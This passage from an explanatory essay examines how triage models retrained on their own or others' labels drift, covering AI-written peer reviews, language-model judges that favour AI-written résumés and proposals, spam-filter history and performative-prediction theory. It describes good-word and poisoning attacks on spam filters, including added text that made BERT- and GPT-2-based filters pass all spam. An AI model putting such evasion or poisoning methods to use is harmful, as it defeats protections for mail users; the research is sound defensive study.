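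Malware research therefore no longer supports a blanket rule against pseudo-labels. They can work when software changes gradually and the old model is still right about most of the new examples. Proposals and bug reports may not meet those conditions. At curl, a model trained in 2025 would probably have kept confidently labelling AI-sounding reports as junk in 2026, and a filter that keeps confident predictions would have let those labels through.

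Pseudo-labels can also make a model more biased while its overall accuracy improves. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested this with a small-image classifier that was biased towards the answer "dog". Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. The model labelled half of the new images in one version and 80 per cent in another. The bias grew in both versions, and faster in the second. Accuracy also rose, by 2.4 per cent in the first version and 1.6 per cent in the second, because the model had more data to learn from. A funder that tracked only overall accuracy could see it rise while the model became more biased against one kind of proposal.

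### Reviews that chatbots write

A score recorded under a reviewer's name may have come from a chatbot. The largest estimate concerns ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) classified 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated. More than half of all the reviews showed some use of AI. Pangram, which conducted the analysis, sells the detector. When it ran the same tool on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classified none as fully AI-generated, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. The true share could be higher if the detector missed text from newer models. *Gen-Review* (2025) reports that another detector suggested reviewers may have used AI assistance to write about 15 per cent of reviews for the 2024 conference.

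The AI-written reviews gave papers higher scores. Pangram's averages were 4.4 for fully AI-generated reviews and 4.1 for human ones, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of a full point for the same conference. It also reports that AI-written reviews put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at scale.

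Chatbots may not have caused the higher scores in either comparison, since people who use them may be more generous reviewers or may have read better papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that avoids this problem. It compared two policies at ICML, another large AI conference. One banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Pangram classified 52 per cent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37 per cent under the looser policy. Average scores were still almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32, as were acceptance rates.

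The experiment is good evidence that allowing limited help does not change scores much. It doesn't measure what happens when a chatbot judges the paper, because both policies prohibited that. In an anonymous survey afterwards, though, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser policy admitted at least one use that it did not allow.

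If a conference trained a triage model on scores like those from ICLR, the higher average would do little harm by itself, because the conference could raise its threshold. The different criteria would matter more, because they change how papers rank. The model would learn a mixture of human reviewers' and chatbots' criteria, and nothing in the records would separate the two. This is an inference from the reviews, as neither study of ICLR trained a model on them.

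### Language models as judges

An institution may also use a language model to supply the labels on purpose, since it can score thousands of submissions far more cheaply than experts can. The labels may then reflect the model's own biases. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang tested nine models with 2,245 résumés and found that language models favour résumés they wrote themselves over equivalent ones by people or other models. Applicants who use the same model as the employer would therefore have an advantage unrelated to the job.

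A small study of research proposals, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), found a broader preference for AI writing. It compared one-page plans for eight projects. For each project, a researcher wrote one plan and three chatbots wrote one each, all from the same title, background and goal. ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans so that small mistakes would not give them away. Four scientists and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

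| Judge | AI-written plans | Human-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four scientists | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

The AI judges favoured the AI-written plans by more than a point on clarity and resource planning, and by about 0.6 to 0.75 of a point on methods and feasibility. They showed no preference for their own maker's models, and both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores. This differs from the résumé result, but a general preference for AI writing would be just as damaging to human applicants.

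It is less clear that the AI judges were wrong. The scientists often disagreed with one another, were not specialists in every topic and also co-wrote the paper. The AI-written plans may have met the scoring guide more completely. But the AI judges and the scientists agreed on the human plans and differed by almost a point on the AI-written ones, which suggests that something about AI writing impressed the AI judges but not the scientists.

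In real reviews at ICLR, by contrast, Emi found that papers with more AI text received lower scores. Those papers may have been worse, and most of the reviews were not fully AI-generated, so AI judges may still prefer AI writing. But the result does show that human-led review doesn't always reward it.

Suppose a funder used AI judges like those in the proposal study and labelled every proposal scoring above 4 as strong. Most AI-written proposals would become good examples and most human-written ones bad examples. A triage model trained on those labels would learn to associate AI style with quality, and applicants would have another reason to use a chatbot. Liu and colleagues warn of such a loop, but they measured only the scores, so its later stages are a prediction.

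A language model may be a poor judge of research even if it doesn't favour AI writing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. A language model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and on which the researchers felt confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. Most models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

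With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objects that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models did little reasoning and could not search the web. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, so a funder that records quick individual judgments may not have much better labels than a language model's.

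Whether the labelling errors are random or systematic matters more than how many there are. If a judge mislabels 40 per cent of proposals at random, strong ones still get the label "strong" more often than weak ones do, and a triage model with enough examples can learn the difference. But if the judge makes the same mistake about every proposal of a certain kind, more examples only reinforce the mistake in the triage model. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of systematic error. When two proposals answered the same research question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

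A judge's instructions can also change the labels. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can recognise unsound research proposals. With a standard prompt, the older open model Llama 3.3 70B caught only 5.4 per cent of the proposals that experts considered unsound, and passed all the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6 per cent but passed only 74.4 per cent of the sound ones. A funder that labelled its proposals with the first prompt would have almost no proposals labelled unsound to train on. If it switched to the second prompt the following year, many similar proposals would get the opposite label.

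## What twenty-five years of spam filtering show

Email providers have dealt with this loop for longer than anyone else. They train filters on recent mail, spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filters, and the rewritten messages enter the next training set. Spam is easy to collect, so researchers have been able to study each step using real messages.

### How word counts become a spam score

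Many early filters relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes spending about six months on such rules. A rule that checked only for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of the spam in Graham's collection and 1.2 per cent of the good mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, because stricter rules also caught more good mail.

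Statistical filters instead learn from labelled mail what distinguishes spam. Mehran Sahami and colleagues published the first one in 1998, using a method called naive Bayes. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in good mail, and treats each word as separate evidence. Graham's essay made a similar method popular.

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. Suppose "refinance" occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the good mail. Graham doubles the count for good mail to make the filter more cautious, so the odds that a message containing the word is spam are 200 to 20, or 10 to 1. If "lenders" has the same odds, a message with both words has odds of 10 × 10, or 100 to 1. That is a spam probability of 99 per cent, and Graham's filter blocks anything above 90 per cent.

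Suppose "tonight" and "apparently" each occur 10 times in the spam and 50 times in the good mail. Doubling the good-mail count makes the odds for each word 10 to 100, or 1 to 10. A spammer who adds both words brings the odds down to 100 × 1/10 × 1/10, which is 1 to 1. The spam probability is now 50 per cent and the message gets through, although the sales pitch hasn't changed.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no good ones, though it had to learn only one person's mail. Retraining also dealt with early tricks such as disguised spellings. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reports that "Viagra" had a spam probability of 98.48 per cent and "V1agra" 99.98 per cent, because hardly anyone but a spammer would write it that way. Graham thought the only trick likely to work was rewriting spam in ordinary language, which software could not do for spammers because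 "it would take AI to do that."

### Good words and retraining

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many innocent words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or good. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, now better known as logistic regression, which adjusts all the word weights together to fit the labels. They set both filters to flag 10 per cent of good mail as spam, a high rate that partly reflects mistakes in the users' labels.

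The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, using the most effective word list of each kind.

| How the spammer picks the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Words found by sending the filter more than 60,000 test emails | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31 per cent less spam. But a spammer who could test it could fool it more easily, because it put very large weights on a few words.

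Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam to the filters. Spammers had been padding their messages this way for some time, and most email was by then spam, so an unusual word picked at random was more likely to have appeared in the spam the filters were trained on than in the good mail.

Lowd and Meek then tested whether retraining would also work against the better word lists. They added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 recent messages, retrained both filters with these messages included, and attacked them again. Before retraining, the strongest attack had made naive Bayes block 87 per cent less spam and maximum entropy 99.9 per cent less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

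The test favored the filters because the second attack drew on the same word lists as the first, and Lowd and Meek chose how heavily to weight the new examples by checking the results on test mail. They "assume (and hope!)" that providers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also worked because the disguised messages were correctly labeled as spam. If users had mislabeled them as good mail, retraining would have made the filters treat the added words as even stronger signs of good mail.

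### When retraining is the weakness

A spammer can also send messages meant to damage the next version of the filter. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The paper assumes that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can send mail but cannot choose the labels, and every attack message enters the training set correctly labelled as spam.

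With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of good mail. Nelson and colleagues conclude that most users would gain nothing from a filter with that error rate. The attack messages contained so much ordinary vocabulary that the filter came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. They were about 1 per cent of the messages but a much larger share of the text, because each one was enormous. At 2 per cent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

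Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. Before a message enters the training set, the first defence trains small filters with and without it and compares their mistakes on mail with known labels. In a preliminary trial, this caught every attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against attackers trying to block a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, because the damage doesn't show up on existing mail. The second defence resets the filter's thresholds after each retraining. This kept good mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then put nearly all the spam in its "unsure" category.

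For years, people had disagreed about how much poisoning mattered, largely according to which filters they sold. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) points out that companies selling statistical filters said it did not work, while those selling other kinds said it did. Graham-Cumming, who also worked on a statistical filter, judged it "real, but either impractical or defeatable". In one of his tests, a filter retrained itself on every message using its own verdicts as labels, and it took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 extra spam messages past it. Nelson and colleagues needed far fewer because they were trying to get good mail blocked, which may be easier.

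The same damage could happen without an attacker. A triage model trained on curl's correct labels from early 2025 would probably have learned to treat ordinary good writing as a sign of junk.

### What users' labels are worth

Spam researchers usually tested filters on mail that experts had carefully labelled, and the best filters made almost no mistakes on it. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, showed that wrong labels from users could harm or even break these filters. They tried several ways to make the filters more robust, which worked well when the wrong labels were random, but real users' mistakes remained difficult to handle.

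People make systematic mistakes when they label email. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports how experts and web volunteers labelled the same set of about 80,000 emails. The volunteers labelled 10.5 per cent of the good emails as spam and 4.2 per cent of the spam as good. A filter trained on such labels would learn to block some kinds of good mail. The best filters had error rates below 0.5 per cent when measured against the experts' labels, so the volunteers were much less accurate than the filters they might be training.

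Bad labels also make it hard to tell whether a filter has improved. Cormack and Kołcz estimate that if 6 per cent of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent can have a measured error rate of 5.5 to 6.5 per cent. A filter with a true error rate of 1 per cent can measure 5 to 7 per cent, so the worse filter could easily appear to be the better one.

Some of the disagreement comes from differing preferences rather than mistakes. Researchers use the term grey mail for messages, such as newsletters, that some people want and others don't. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) concludes that even the best possible filter will do badly on grey mail unless it accounts for each user's preferences.

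Most users never label anything. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, who worked on Gmail's spam filter, describe how this affected it in *The War Against Spam* (2007). Suppose 1,000 people receive a new kind of spam and 300 of them report it. If the provider counts unreported mail as good, its training set gains 700 copies labelled as good and 300 labelled as spam. Few people look in their spam folders either, so most wrongly blocked mail stays labelled as spam. Google used rules of thumb to choose which messages to train on. The patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* proposes the more direct solution of asking users about a selection of their mail, including messages that the filter would have blocked.

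A provider can also train a new filter on an existing filter's verdicts, without input from users. Cormack and Mojdeh (2009), in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, found that this can work surprisingly well or make things worse. The table shows the share of spam that each filter missed. Within each column, the filters wrongly blocked the same share of good mail.

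| | Existing filter: commercial desktop product | Existing filter: SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|
| Existing filter | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Naive Bayes trained on its verdicts | 0.3% | 18.9% |
| Logistic regression trained on its verdicts | 6.0% | 31.4% |
| Logistic regression trained on human feedback for about 1% of messages | 0.04% | 0.65% |

The desktop product looked for near-copies of messages that someone had already reported, so it missed spam that nobody had reported yet. A new filter can't identify those messages from their text, so the mistakes are effectively random, and naive Bayes averages them out. SpamAssassin made some of its decisions from patterns in the text, which a new filter can learn along with the mistakes they cause. Logistic regression fits its labels more closely than naive Bayes does, and it copied more of both products' errors.

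A triage model that learns from its predecessor's verdicts on the same text is like the filters trained on SpamAssassin. A little human feedback helped far more. For the desktop product's mail, the filter received at most 1,000 correct labels among 123,100 messages, and it selected which messages to have labeled. Those labels came from the researchers' answer key, but the feedback in the SpamAssassin column came from the person who received the mail.

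### How fast filters age

The content of spam changes quickly. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, describes how spam advertising decks of playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials filled inboxes in the spring of 2003. The words that identified these messages were soon of little use. The proportion of mail that is spam also varies. In one person's mailbox, the daily figure ranged from 32 to 90 per cent within a single month.

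Filters trained on old mail nevertheless held up better than one might expect. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) tested the effect of ageing training data on two people's mail, covering eight and eleven months. They measured how often the filter would rank a random good message as more spam-like than a random spam message. In one mailbox this rose from 0.02 per cent with fresh training data to between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent with data six or seven months old. In the other it rose only from about 0.015 to 0.025 per cent over the whole period. They tested only one type of filter on two mailboxes, so the results may not hold more widely.

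Replacing only half of the training data did more harm than replacing none of it. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack combined new spam with old good mail from the first mailbox, the filter caught almost all the spam but also blocked a lot of good mail. It had learned to recognise new messages instead of spam, using clues such as server names and the format of message numbers. After the researchers removed these clues, adding newer examples of only spam or only good mail usually helped.

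Institutions could easily make the same mistake, because they often learn about failures sooner than successes. A funder can record a rejection at once, but may need years to find out whether a funded project produced good science. If it retrained its model on this year's rejections and on successes from several years ago, the model could learn to reject whatever is new this year, including the latest chatbot's phrases. This hasn't been tested on proposals. A funder that used reviewers' scores as labels would avoid the problem, because reviewers score good and bad proposals at the same time.

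### Why providers look beyond the text

In Martins da Cruz and Cormack's tests, the body of an email went out of date faster than its headers, which record where it came from and the route it took. Spammers can change their wording in minutes, but finding new computers to send from takes more effort. Taylor and colleagues report that the content and source of a determined campaign could both change hourly, so a provider couldn't wait for enough labels on each new wording.

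Gmail therefore also recorded how much spam and how much good mail came from each internet address and domain. It used this record to give each sender a reputation score, and sent messages from senders with very low scores straight to the spam folder. This works only if a spammer can't pretend to be someone else. Two authentication systems, SPF and DKIM, let the receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it claims. By 2009, most large providers used sender reputation, according to MAAWG (2009), an industry group that fights email abuse.

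Spammers can also be detected by the volume of mail they send. Graham estimated in 2002 that at best 15 in every million recipients responded to spam, compared with 3,000 per million for a printed catalogue. So a spammer has to send a huge number of messages to make money, and a large provider receives many of them. The desktop product in Cormack and Mojdeh's test relied on this by looking for near-copies of reported spam.

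Spammers adapted to these signals. As authentication spread, they began to send from free accounts at reputable providers, including Gmail. They created thousands of accounts automatically and got people to solve the puzzles meant to keep software out. Reputation can also create a feedback loop. Gmail calculated a sender's reputation partly from its filter's decisions, so a wrongly blocked message lowered the sender's score and made the next message more likely to be blocked, unless enough recipients moved the mail out of their spam folders.

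### What AI-written spam has changed

Spammers now have the rewriting software that Graham thought was out of reach. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, estimate that language models wrote at least 51 per cent of the spam in their data by April 2025. The share was 14 per cent for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get money. The data came from Barracuda, an email security company, and began in February 2022. To train their detectors, the researchers assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release.

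Spammers seem to use language models to polish their messages and to produce many versions of the same one, which makes near-copies harder to find. AI's 51% share of spam is weak evidence of how well filters cope, because the data included only emails already recognised as spam or malicious. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was not worried by the figure as long as the spam remains text.

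Some evidence suggests that older training data still helps. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a model trained only on traditional phishing and harmless email. On 333 AI-written phishing emails aimed at particular people, it had an F1 score of 91 per cent, a measure that combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flags that are correct. The AI-written phishing in this small set must therefore still have a good deal in common with the older kind.

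Adding good words to spam still works too. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters built on BERT and GPT-2, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. Both filters were about 99 per cent accurate on a standard set of emails, but when certain words or sentences were added to the start of each message, neither flagged any spam. Both models read words in context, which naive Bayes can't do, but that didn't protect them. Larger models may be harder to fool.

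The bigger change may be that criminals can target each person more precisely. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* used software to look up each person online and write them an individual email. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, whether a person or a language model had written the generic version, so the gain came from the personal details and not from better prose. The study didn't test whether filters catch such emails, but providers can rely less on spotting many copies of the same message when every recipient gets a different one.

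### Where the comparison breaks down

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as information crafted for delivery to many people in spite of their wishes. The sender succeeds only if the filter fails. Applicants and funders are not opposed in this way, since funders want good proposals and most applicants are trying to write one. The same is true of most people who ask a chatbot to help with a complaint or a court filing.

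A spam filter that learns to recognize "V1agra" becomes more accurate than before, because the misspelling identifies spammers. But when good and bad applicants all use the same chatbots, writing style no longer distinguishes them, and retraining can't recover the information that polish used to provide.

Labels are the other large difference, though their number may matter less than it seems to. The 5,000 messages that Lowd and Meek used for retraining came from about a week's mail. ”la Caixa” sent 638 proposals to peer review in its 2025 round, so it would need almost eight years to collect as many labels at that rate. Cormack and Mojdeh's filter did very well with at most 1,000, which the foundation could collect in two rounds. But those labels were correct, and the question was easy: people asked to sort email get 3 to 7 per cent of it wrong, according to Cormack and Kołcz, whereas the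 experts who compared research proposals for *TASTE* at first agreed only about half the time. A funder's thousand labels therefore contain much less information, and they arrive after the chatbots have changed. Court decisions take a long time too, and a judge may decide a case on a point unrelated to how well the claim was written.

Most institutions can't fall back on information about the sender either. A spammer needs to send millions of messages, but an applicant needs only one good proposal, so volume isn't a useful signal. Using reputation would favour people with a record over newcomers, and ”la Caixa” deliberately keeps applicants' identities from its model. A court generally can't turn people away just because it has never heard of them. Fees and identity checks might replace some of the missing information, but they would also put off some of the people these institutions exist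 to serve.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. Someone expecting an email can look in the spam folder or ask the sender to try again. An applicant whom ”la Caixa” wrongly screens out can't appeal and, under the newest rules, can't lead a proposal in the next round.

The comparison with spam filtering works best for institutions that receive submissions in bulk. The CFPB could use each sender's history and the number of near-identical complaints to sort what it receives, much as an email provider does. But companies grant relief in response to many credit reporting complaints, so a filter that treated bulk complaints as spam could block many complaints from people whose records needed correcting.

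## What repeated retraining does in theory

Retraining usually helps a spam filter recover, but a triage model influences the labels it is later trained on, so retraining may repeat its mistakes instead of removing them. Performative prediction, the theory of models whose use changes the data they later learn from, gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges, though it can converge to a poor model.

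Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field with *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the mix of submissions and labels that an institution receives while it uses that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this mix is fixed, but here it depends on the model. The mix can change even when nobody is gaming the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest.

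The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how wrong model θ is about *z*, a submission together with its label. After using version θₜ for a while, the institution retrains by picking the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that θₜ produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θₜ).

Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. If it returns the model that the institution is already using, that model is performatively stable. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when each candidate faces the data it would itself produce:

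argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

### Stable models and optimal models

A small example, adapted from one in the 2020 paper, shows how the two differ. Suppose a funder receives equal numbers of proposals of types A and B. Reviewers working alone would approve 65 per cent of type A and 35 per cent of type B, but they see the model's predicted approval rate for each type and lean towards it. For every four points the prediction is above 50 per cent, they approve one percentage point more than they would alone, and for every four points it is below, they approve one point less.

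The funder's first model is trained before reviewers see any scores, so it predicts 65 per cent approval for type A. Reviewers who see that prediction approve 68.75 per cent. The next version predicts 68.75 per cent, reviewers approve 69.7 per cent, and with further retraining both figures settle at 70 per cent. A prediction of 70 per cent is stable because reviewers who see it approve exactly 70 per cent.

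The optimal model is the one that best predicts the labels. It predicts 80 per cent, although reviewers then approve only 72.5 per cent. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.205 against 0.210, because reviewers' decisions are easier to predict when the model pushes them further from 50 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term steering when a model reduces its loss by changing the data instead of learning from it, which a funder would not want. The optimal and stable models are both further than the first model from what reviewers think on their own.

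The optimal model is more useful when submitters respond to the model but the labels stay correct. In the earlier example of applicants who rewrite up to a funder's threshold, retraining stopped at about 7, although 8 would have kept out every weak proposal. Every threshold from 7 to 8 is stable, because no other threshold makes fewer mistakes on the data that threshold produces. Retraining raises the threshold from 6 and stops at the first stable one, which is the worst of them.

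The funder's data would not reveal this. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an institution can check that a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but to show that the model is optimal, it must know what data every other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data the institution receives never contradicts its beliefs.

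### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, while β and γ together limit how strongly the model responds to the data. Suppose two versions of the model have settings that differ by a distance *r*. Their data then differ by at most ε*r*, measured as the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn one set into the other. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β, so the slope of the average loss changes by at most βε*r*. The loss must also be bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least γ, so this change in slope moves its lowest point by at most βε*r*/γ.

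Retraining therefore turns a gap of *r* between two models into a gap of at most (εβ/γ)*r*. If εβ/γ is below 1, the gap shrinks every round, and all starting models converge to the same model. If εβ/γ is 0.5, less than 1 per cent of the gap is left after seven rounds. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most *L*, stable and optimal models are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, so they are close together when ε is small.

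The paper tests this on a simulated lender, using the records of 18,357 real people, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted on a loan. Each record has ten features. The borrowers' reactions are invented. Borrowers can change three features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold. Each borrower shifts each of these features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowers their predicted risk, and still defaults or repays as before. The lender then refits its model.

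The model settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, which the researchers could plot, the model swung back and forth between distant settings.

The condition is conservative, so a triage model does not necessarily become unstable when ε exceeds γ/β. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the condition. A variant that adjusts the model by one small step per round also settled when ε was small, although none of the tested values met the condition proved for that variant.

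Language models do push in that direction, however. In the simulation, changing the features by a distance *r* costs a borrower *r*²/(2ε), so if chatbots cut that cost to a tenth for rewriting, ε rises tenfold. The theory doesn't give a value of ε for a real funder, and the large networks that read proposals don't have the bowl-shaped loss it assumes.

### Cut-offs and endless cycles

The condition also requires that small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. Most triage systems don't meet this requirement because they use a cut-off, so a tiny change in score can decide whether anyone reads a proposal.

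Economists worked out in the 1950s why jumps matter. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, asked whether a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the answer by plotting the outcome against the forecast, both between 0 and 1. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, the curve has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is right. If the outcome jumps, the curve can skip over the diagonal without meeting it, in which case no forecast is right.

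*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a real example of a jump in graduation rates, from Wisconsin's public schools. Schools there help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so students just below it graduate much more often than those just above.

In bug triage, suppose that junk reporters copy any type of report that a software project's model predicts is mostly valid, and abandon that type once the model predicts it is mostly junk. After the first prediction, none of the reports are valid. After the second, only people with real findings still send them, so all of them are valid. No prediction is stable, because the reporters' response makes each one wrong, and a project that retrains on the latest reports will switch between the two predictions forever.

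Farina and Perdomo prove that an institution can achieve stability by using a mixture of model versions. It trains each version on all the data so far, keeps the old versions, and picks one at random for each new submission. In the bug report example, if the model first predicts that no reports are valid, the later predictions are 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and approach one half. The mixture is stable however people respond, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced. A single stable model may not exist. Even when one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning that it is as hard as a family of problems with no known efficient method.

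The institution in the proof retrains after every submission, which a funder cannot do. Keeping all the old data can also make the model less accurate when submissions change as quickly as they did at curl.

A model that is stable under retraining may still be useless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an extreme case in which people follow the prediction almost exactly. If the model predicts an outcome with probability *p*, the true probability is *p* + 0.01 when *p* is at most one half, and *p* − 0.01 when it is higher. A model that switches at random between one half and slightly more is right on average, and retraining gives no reason to change it. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any model can have in this case, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of 0.01.

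If reviewers followed a funder's model this closely, a model that gave every proposal a 50 per cent chance of approval would look perfectly calibrated. One that gave every proposal no chance would look almost perfectly accurate, since reviewers would approve only one in a hundred. Neither would help the funder find good science. To show whether retraining leads towards quality, the theory must explain how the labels come to reflect the quality of proposals.

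### The stable-signal theorem

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supplies one. The label has a part that depends on the submission itself and not on the deployed model's score, which Hardt calls the stable signal. Let *q*(*x*) be this signal for a text with features *x*, and let *f*ₜ(*x*) be the score from version *t* of the model. Both count from the average, so a positive number means better than average. The average label for the text is

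*a* *q*(*x*) + *b* *f*ₜ(*x*),

where *a* is the strength of the signal and *b* is the strength of the feedback. (Hardt writes α, β and δ where *a*, *b* and *d* stand here. That β has nothing to do with the β in the convergence condition.)

The institution retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of *d* times the squared score, which discourages extreme scores. If the average label for a text is *m*, the best score *u* minimises (*u* − *m*)² + *du*², which gives *u* = *m*/(1 + *d*). The next version's score is therefore

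*f*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = [*a* *q*(*x*) + *b* *f*ₜ(*x*)] / (1 + *d*).

Scores stop changing when *f*ₜ₊₁ and *f*ₜ are equal, which happens at

*F*(*x*) = *a* *q*(*x*) / (1 + *d* − *b*).

Subtracting this limit from both sides of the update rule shows how the error shrinks:

*f*ₜ₊₁(*x*) − *F*(*x*) = [*b*/(1 + *d*)] × [*f*ₜ(*x*) − *F*(*x*)].

Each retraining multiplies the scores' distance from their limit by *b*/(1 + *d*). The scores converge from any starting point if *b* lies between −(1 + *d*) and 1 + *d*. The limit is proportional to the signal even if *a* is tiny. The frequency of each kind of text doesn't matter, because the best score for a text depends only on that text's own average label.

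Suppose reviewers' scores are 10 per cent quality and 90 per cent deference to the model, so *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, and there is no penalty. The limit is then 0.1*q*/(1 − 0.9) = *q*. In Hardt's example, a website's display ranking determines 90 per cent of a click and the item's quality determines 10 per cent, yet retraining still eventually settles on quality.

Retraining can take a long time to correct an error. Suppose an unusual proposal has a true quality of +1, but the first model scores it at −1. The next three versions score it at −0.80, −0.62 and −0.46, and its score doesn't rise above the average until the seventh retraining. After ten rounds, 35 per cent of the original error remains. The error takes 22 rounds to fall below a tenth of its original size, or 22 years if the funder retrains annually, as ”la Caixa” plans to.

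Deference of 90 per cent is probably too high for that foundation, because its reviewers overruled about a third of the flags. That fraction can't be converted directly into a value for *b*, however, and the table shows how much the results depend on *b*.

| Signal *a* | Feedback *b* | Penalty *d* | Error multiplied each round by | Scores settle at | Rounds until the error is below a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
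| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | *q* | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | *q* | 22 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | *q*/6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | No limit | Never |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | *q*/3 | 11 |

When *b* is 1.2, reviewers exaggerate differences in the model's scores, so a proposal scored one point lower gets a label 1.2 points lower. Without a penalty, the scores grow without limit and their ranking settles into the wrong order. The update rule gives *f*ₜ + *q*/2 = 1.2ᵗ × (*f*₀ + *q*/2), so the long-run ranking follows *f*₀ + *q*/2, in which the first model's scores count twice as much as quality. With a penalty of 0.5, the scores settle at a third of the true quality. This understates the differences between proposals but ranks them correctly, which is enough for a funder who only needs to choose the best ones.

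Developers normally use such a penalty to stop a model from fitting accidents in its training data. Here it limits the feedback.

### Where the penalty stops helping

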